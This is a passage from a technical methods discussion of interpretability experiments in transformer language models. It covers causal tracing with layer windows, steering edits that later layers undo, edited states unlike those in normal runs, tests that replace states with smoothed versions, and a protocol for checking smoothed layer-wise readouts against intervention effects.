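These numbers allow a rough test of the smooth fit described above. With λ = 10 and a proportional link, a 36% effect at layer 10 implies about 13% at layer 8, or 29 of the 224 questions. The actual number was at most about five. A step fit is consistent with this result, but so is a much lighter smoother with λ = 0.6, which predicts about 2% at layer 8.

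The experiment gives less information about how sharply the effect begins. After the jump, the success rate rises with depth, but so does the size of the moves. To compare how abruptly the two curves change, a researcher would need to use moves of the same size at every layer around the jump.

Rana also warns that the late moves are large and close to the output, so they could write the answer directly into the state. The 83% to 97% success rates are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Rana gives more weight to the fact that moves before the jump failed, as did random moves of the same length.

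### Windows of layers smooth the causal profile

Researchers often intervene on several neighbouring layers at once, because the effects of single layers can be small. Kevin Meng and others, who introduced causal tracing in 2022, corrupted a prompt and then restored the original MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time to see whether the correct answer came back. If the effects of single layers simply add up, a window of w layers starting at layer ℓ has the effect

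C_w(ℓ) = C(ℓ) + C(ℓ+1) + … + C(ℓ+w−1)

This is w times a moving average, so it blurs the causal profile just as a moving average blurs a readout. If only layer 16 mattered, all ten windows that include it would have the same effect, and the profile would show a plateau ten layers wide.

Restoring several adjacent layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, while it recalled facts. The peak effect of restoring a window of layers was 1.40 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

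Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from passing between its layers, or the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single effects are small. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, a 2026 study of how models read bar charts, similarly treats a stronger effect from a window of two or four layers as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that each layer does the same work.

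Windows also affect which layers a study reports as best. Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect of steering at each layer separately, chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, and steered all five together. The chosen windows were layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. The best single layers for detection were 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for awareness of high stakes.

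The large gaps of nine and ten layers may partly reflect the different rules used to choose the layers. Five neighbouring layers with effects of 0.1 each have a larger total effect than a lone layer with 0.4, so the chosen window need not contain the best single layer. Bajwa and Poesio used the window because the effects were spread over neighbouring layers, which makes sense for steering. To compare two curves, a researcher should either use single layers for both or average the readout over the same window. Averaging also raises the correlation that unrelated curves show by chance.

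### Later layers can undo an edit

An intervention at one layer can fail even though the model uses the information there. In *Stories in Space*, the effect of steering Llama-3.1-8B at a single layer faded when the steering followed a probe's direction. Steering a single layer along the difference between two groups' average states worked. The failure therefore depended on the choice of direction and did not show that the layer was unimportant.

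Fernando and Guitchounts saw a more general kind of recovery in the same model. They reduced the states to their first two principal components, replaced the state at a chosen layer with one rebuilt from an arbitrary point in that plane, and let the model continue. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, but those displaced at the very start or at layer 31 often ended up far from it. After layer 31, hardly any layers remain to correct the state.

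These displacements were drastic, since a state rebuilt from two components lacks almost everything specific to the prompt. *Transformer Dynamics* acknowledges that they may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. The experiment also used only one prompt. It measured recovery in the plane, so it does not show that the model's output recovered. Still, the result is a reason to expect edits in the middle layers to have smaller effects than their size suggests.

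A researcher can check whether an edit survives by measuring it at every later layer m:

r(m) = [h′(m) − h(m)] · v(m) / ‖v(m)‖²

Here h(m) and h′(m) are the states without and with the edit, and v(m) is the difference at layer m between the average states of the two groups. If r(m) is 1, the edited state is still a full group difference away from the original. If r(m) falls to zero before the last layer, the later layers have removed the edit, and a null result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the property. If r(m) stays near 1 and the answer doesn't change, the null result is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use it.

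Another way to prevent recovery is to repeat the edit at several layers. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, steered the last ten prefitted layers together so that the model could not overwrite the change or recompute the original concept. Like a ten-layer window, this blurs the result across those layers, so it is better for testing whether the model uses a concept than for finding where it does.

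Komanduri and colleagues' outcome measure is also useful at single layers. They raised the strength of the push in steps of 1% of the state's length until the answer's meaning changed, and recorded that strength. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average was 15% for correct answers and 5% for wrong ones. A push of fixed strength can have almost no effect, or close to its maximum effect, at many layers, which hides the differences between them. To test a trajectory, the researcher should record the smallest push that produces the predicted answer, rather than any change in meaning, and compare it with the smallest random push that produces the same answer.

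### Edited states that the model never produces

An edit can also work for the wrong reason. The later layers were trained on states that occur during normal runs, so their response to other states may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce states unlike those in normal runs. Some of these states are harmless, but others activate circuits that play no part in the model's normal behaviour.

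Makelov and others showed that an edit can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, which can mislead researchers. Wu and others disputed how common this is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to make the problem measurable by giving real models extra pathways that do nothing on the benchmark prompts. Researchers then know which interventions succeed through an added pathway and can test whether a detector finds them.

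Corrupting prompts can cause the same trouble. Early causal tracing added random noise to the input vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". With noise, the causal profile for factual recall had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and barely stood out. They recommend swapping words where possible because the prompts remain ordinary text. They do not claim that the noise peak is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

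To find unusual states after an edit, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(h − μ) · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)]

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal states. This measures how far a state is from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction. By default, the library flags an edited state if D exceeds 2. It then classes the edit as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two prompts.

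Neither threshold works well for whole states. For Gaussian states with d coordinates, D² averages d, so a normal state with 4,096 coordinates has a D of about 64. A better rule flags an edited state if its D is larger than that of, say, 99% of held-out normal states. Computing D from the leading principal components helps, because estimating a full covariance matrix takes more states than there are coordinates. The second threshold would also class every successful edit of an unusual state as harmful. Such an edit is worth checking, but it may have worked through the model's normal mechanism.

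Random controls measure how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a graded version. It replaces the transferred state h with

‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the direction of h and û is a random direction at right angles to it. Lowering α from 1 to 0 removes the content of the state while keeping its length. Success fell steadily, to 20.7% for a fully random direction. In Rana's experiment, random moves gave the right answer in only 2% to 4% of cases. The rate varies too much between experiments for anyone to assume it.

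### Replacing a state with its smoothed version

The interventions so far test a claim about one property, such as the answer to a question. Researchers can also test the smoother itself. They replace the state at layer ℓ with its smoothed version, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's output changes. If the smoother removes only what has no effect on the later layers, the output should hardly change.

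A three-layer average makes the replacement easy to write down. If u(ℓ) is the update that layer ℓ adds to the state, the smoothed state is

h̃(ℓ) = [h(ℓ−1) + h(ℓ) + h(ℓ+1)] / 3 = h(ℓ) + [u(ℓ+1) − u(ℓ)] / 3

The smoother removes a third of what layer ℓ has just added and adds a third of what layer ℓ+1 is about to add. It can therefore give the model part of a result before the model has computed it. If the output changes, either the removal or the addition could be the cause. Averaging only layers ℓ−1 and ℓ avoids this ambiguity, because it removes half of what layer ℓ added and adds nothing from later layers.

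Any change to a state will alter the output somewhat, so the test needs a comparison. Let p be the model's original distribution over next tokens, and compute

R = KL(p, output after smoothing) / average KL(p, output after a random change of equal length)

If R is well above 1, the smoothing did more damage than its size explains, which suggests that it removed something the later layers use.

The blog post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* applied this test to sparse autoencoders instead of smoothers. Replacing states in GPT-2 small with the autoencoders' reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same magnitude did. The ratio was still above 2 when only one token's state was replaced.

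Several commenters doubted that a random direction was a fair comparison. Work on the shape of low-loss regions, the sets of states from which a model still predicts well, supports their doubt. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, show that for a small change δ

KL ≈ ½ δ · Kδ

where the matrix K describes how strongly the output responds to each direction of change in the state. In the models they tested, changes of equal length differed in their effect by orders of magnitude, depending on whether they lay in directions to which K is sensitive. The number of sensitive directions was far below the number of coordinates.

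Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, and the output responds equally to 40 directions and ignores the rest. A random change has on average 1% of its squared length in those 40 directions. A change with 4% there would give R = 4, even though the output ignores the other 96%. Nearly any change that resembles the normal differences between states might give R = 4, so this value would not show that the smoother removed something special.

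The comparison should therefore use random changes that resemble real variation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved states towards random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real states. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reran the autoencoder test with such comparisons, and most of the gap disappeared, though the amount varied by layer. For smoothing, a stricter comparison would take the change that the same smoother makes to another prompt at the same layer and rescale it to the length of the change being tested. The lengths have to match closely because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the length.

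A smoother can stay closer to the real states and still do more damage. Yoo's experiments replaced a layer's output with a prediction from each token's own state, using either linear maps or small neural networks. The linear maps had a slightly lower average error relative to the state's length (0.41 against 0.43), but they changed the model's output almost twice as much (an average KL of 0.0036 against 0.0019). For the worst linear predictions, the size of the error was almost uncorrelated with the change in the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.06). Choosing a smoother for the states by squared error alone could therefore select the more harmful one.

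A low R is ambiguous in the middle layers. Displaced states tended to recover there in Fernando and Guitchounts's experiment, so the later layers might restore what the smoother removed. The output at one position also predicts only the next token, and the lost information might affect later predictions. Measuring KL over the next several tokens of a fixed text reduces this second problem.

Most of the curves that researchers smooth are readouts, and a smoothed readout does not specify a whole state. For a linear readout w · h, the smallest change that gives the state the fitted value f̂(ℓ) is

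h̃(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + [f̂(ℓ) − w · h(ℓ)] w / ‖w‖²

If the log-odds of "plasma" dip at layer 31 and the smoother fills in the dip, this edit raises the log-odds at layer 31 to the smoothed value by changing the activation only along w. If the output then changes more than it does under matched controls, that would mean the later layers respond to the dip. If it doesn't, the dip may have no function, or the model may read the information from a different direction.

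### Choosing the penalty weight by interventions

Interventions could also help to choose λ. Holding out prompts selects the λ that best predicts the readout for new prompts. One could instead select the λ whose curve best predicts the effects of held-out interventions, by minimising

V(λ) = Σ [C(ℓ) − a f̂_λ(ℓ) − b]²

where C(ℓ) is the measured effect at layer ℓ, f̂_λ is the curve fitted with λ, and the sum runs over the held-out interventions. The researcher estimates the scale a and the offset b from other interventions. The candidates should include the raw curve (λ = 0) and a step fit. In the Llama-3.2-1B example, this rule would favour λ = 0.6 over λ = 10.

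If the readout and the causal profile have different shapes because they measure different things, this proposed rule will pick whichever λ hides the difference. For example, a causal profile from ten-layer windows would favour a large λ even if the readout truly jumps. The rule is only worth using if the best curve predicts the held-out effects clearly better than a constant or a straight line over depth. The interventions used to choose λ can't also serve as evidence for the resulting curve, so the final test needs new ones.

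### A protocol

The steps below put these checks in order, so that each result is interpretable before the researcher moves on to the next.

1. **State the prediction.** Write down the layer where the effect should begin, how many layers it should take to reach full size, the direction of the edit, the outcome, and the assumed link between the readout and the effect. Fix λ at this point.
2. **Split the prompts.** Use one part to fit the curve and estimate the directions, and the other for interventions. Rana kept all questions about the same person, town or film in the same part, because they are nearly copies of each other.
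3. **Check that the method can work.** *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) sets a useful threshold: patching must recover the original answer in at least 80% of cases. Llama-3-8B passed with 90%, while Qwen2.5-7B reached only 67%, so its causal profile counted as exploratory.
4. **Intervene on single layers.** Cover every layer within about five of the predicted onset and a few layers further away. Use several sizes of edit, measured as fractions of the state's length, and repeat the same sizes before and after the onset.
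5. **Run the controls.** At each layer and size, include random changes that match the covariance of real states, and moves towards a third answer. Subtract the rate at which the random changes produce the predicted answer.
6. **Follow each edit through the later layers.** If it fades, try a direction based on the difference between group averages, and then a band of layers. Average the readout over the same band before comparing the two curves.
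7. **Look for unusual states.** Compare each edited state's distance from the mean with the distances of held-out normal states. Repeat the analysis without the most unusual ones, or with states patched from real prompts.
8. **Replace states with their smoothed versions.** Do this where the raw and fitted curves differ most, and compare the change in output with the changes from matched controls.
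9. **Compare the results with the prediction.** Resample whole prompts to get intervals for the onset and size of the effect. A clear effect well before the predicted onset counts against the curve. So does a lack of effect after it, provided that the method passed step 3 and the edits survived in step 6. Report how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If none of 200 answers changes, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.
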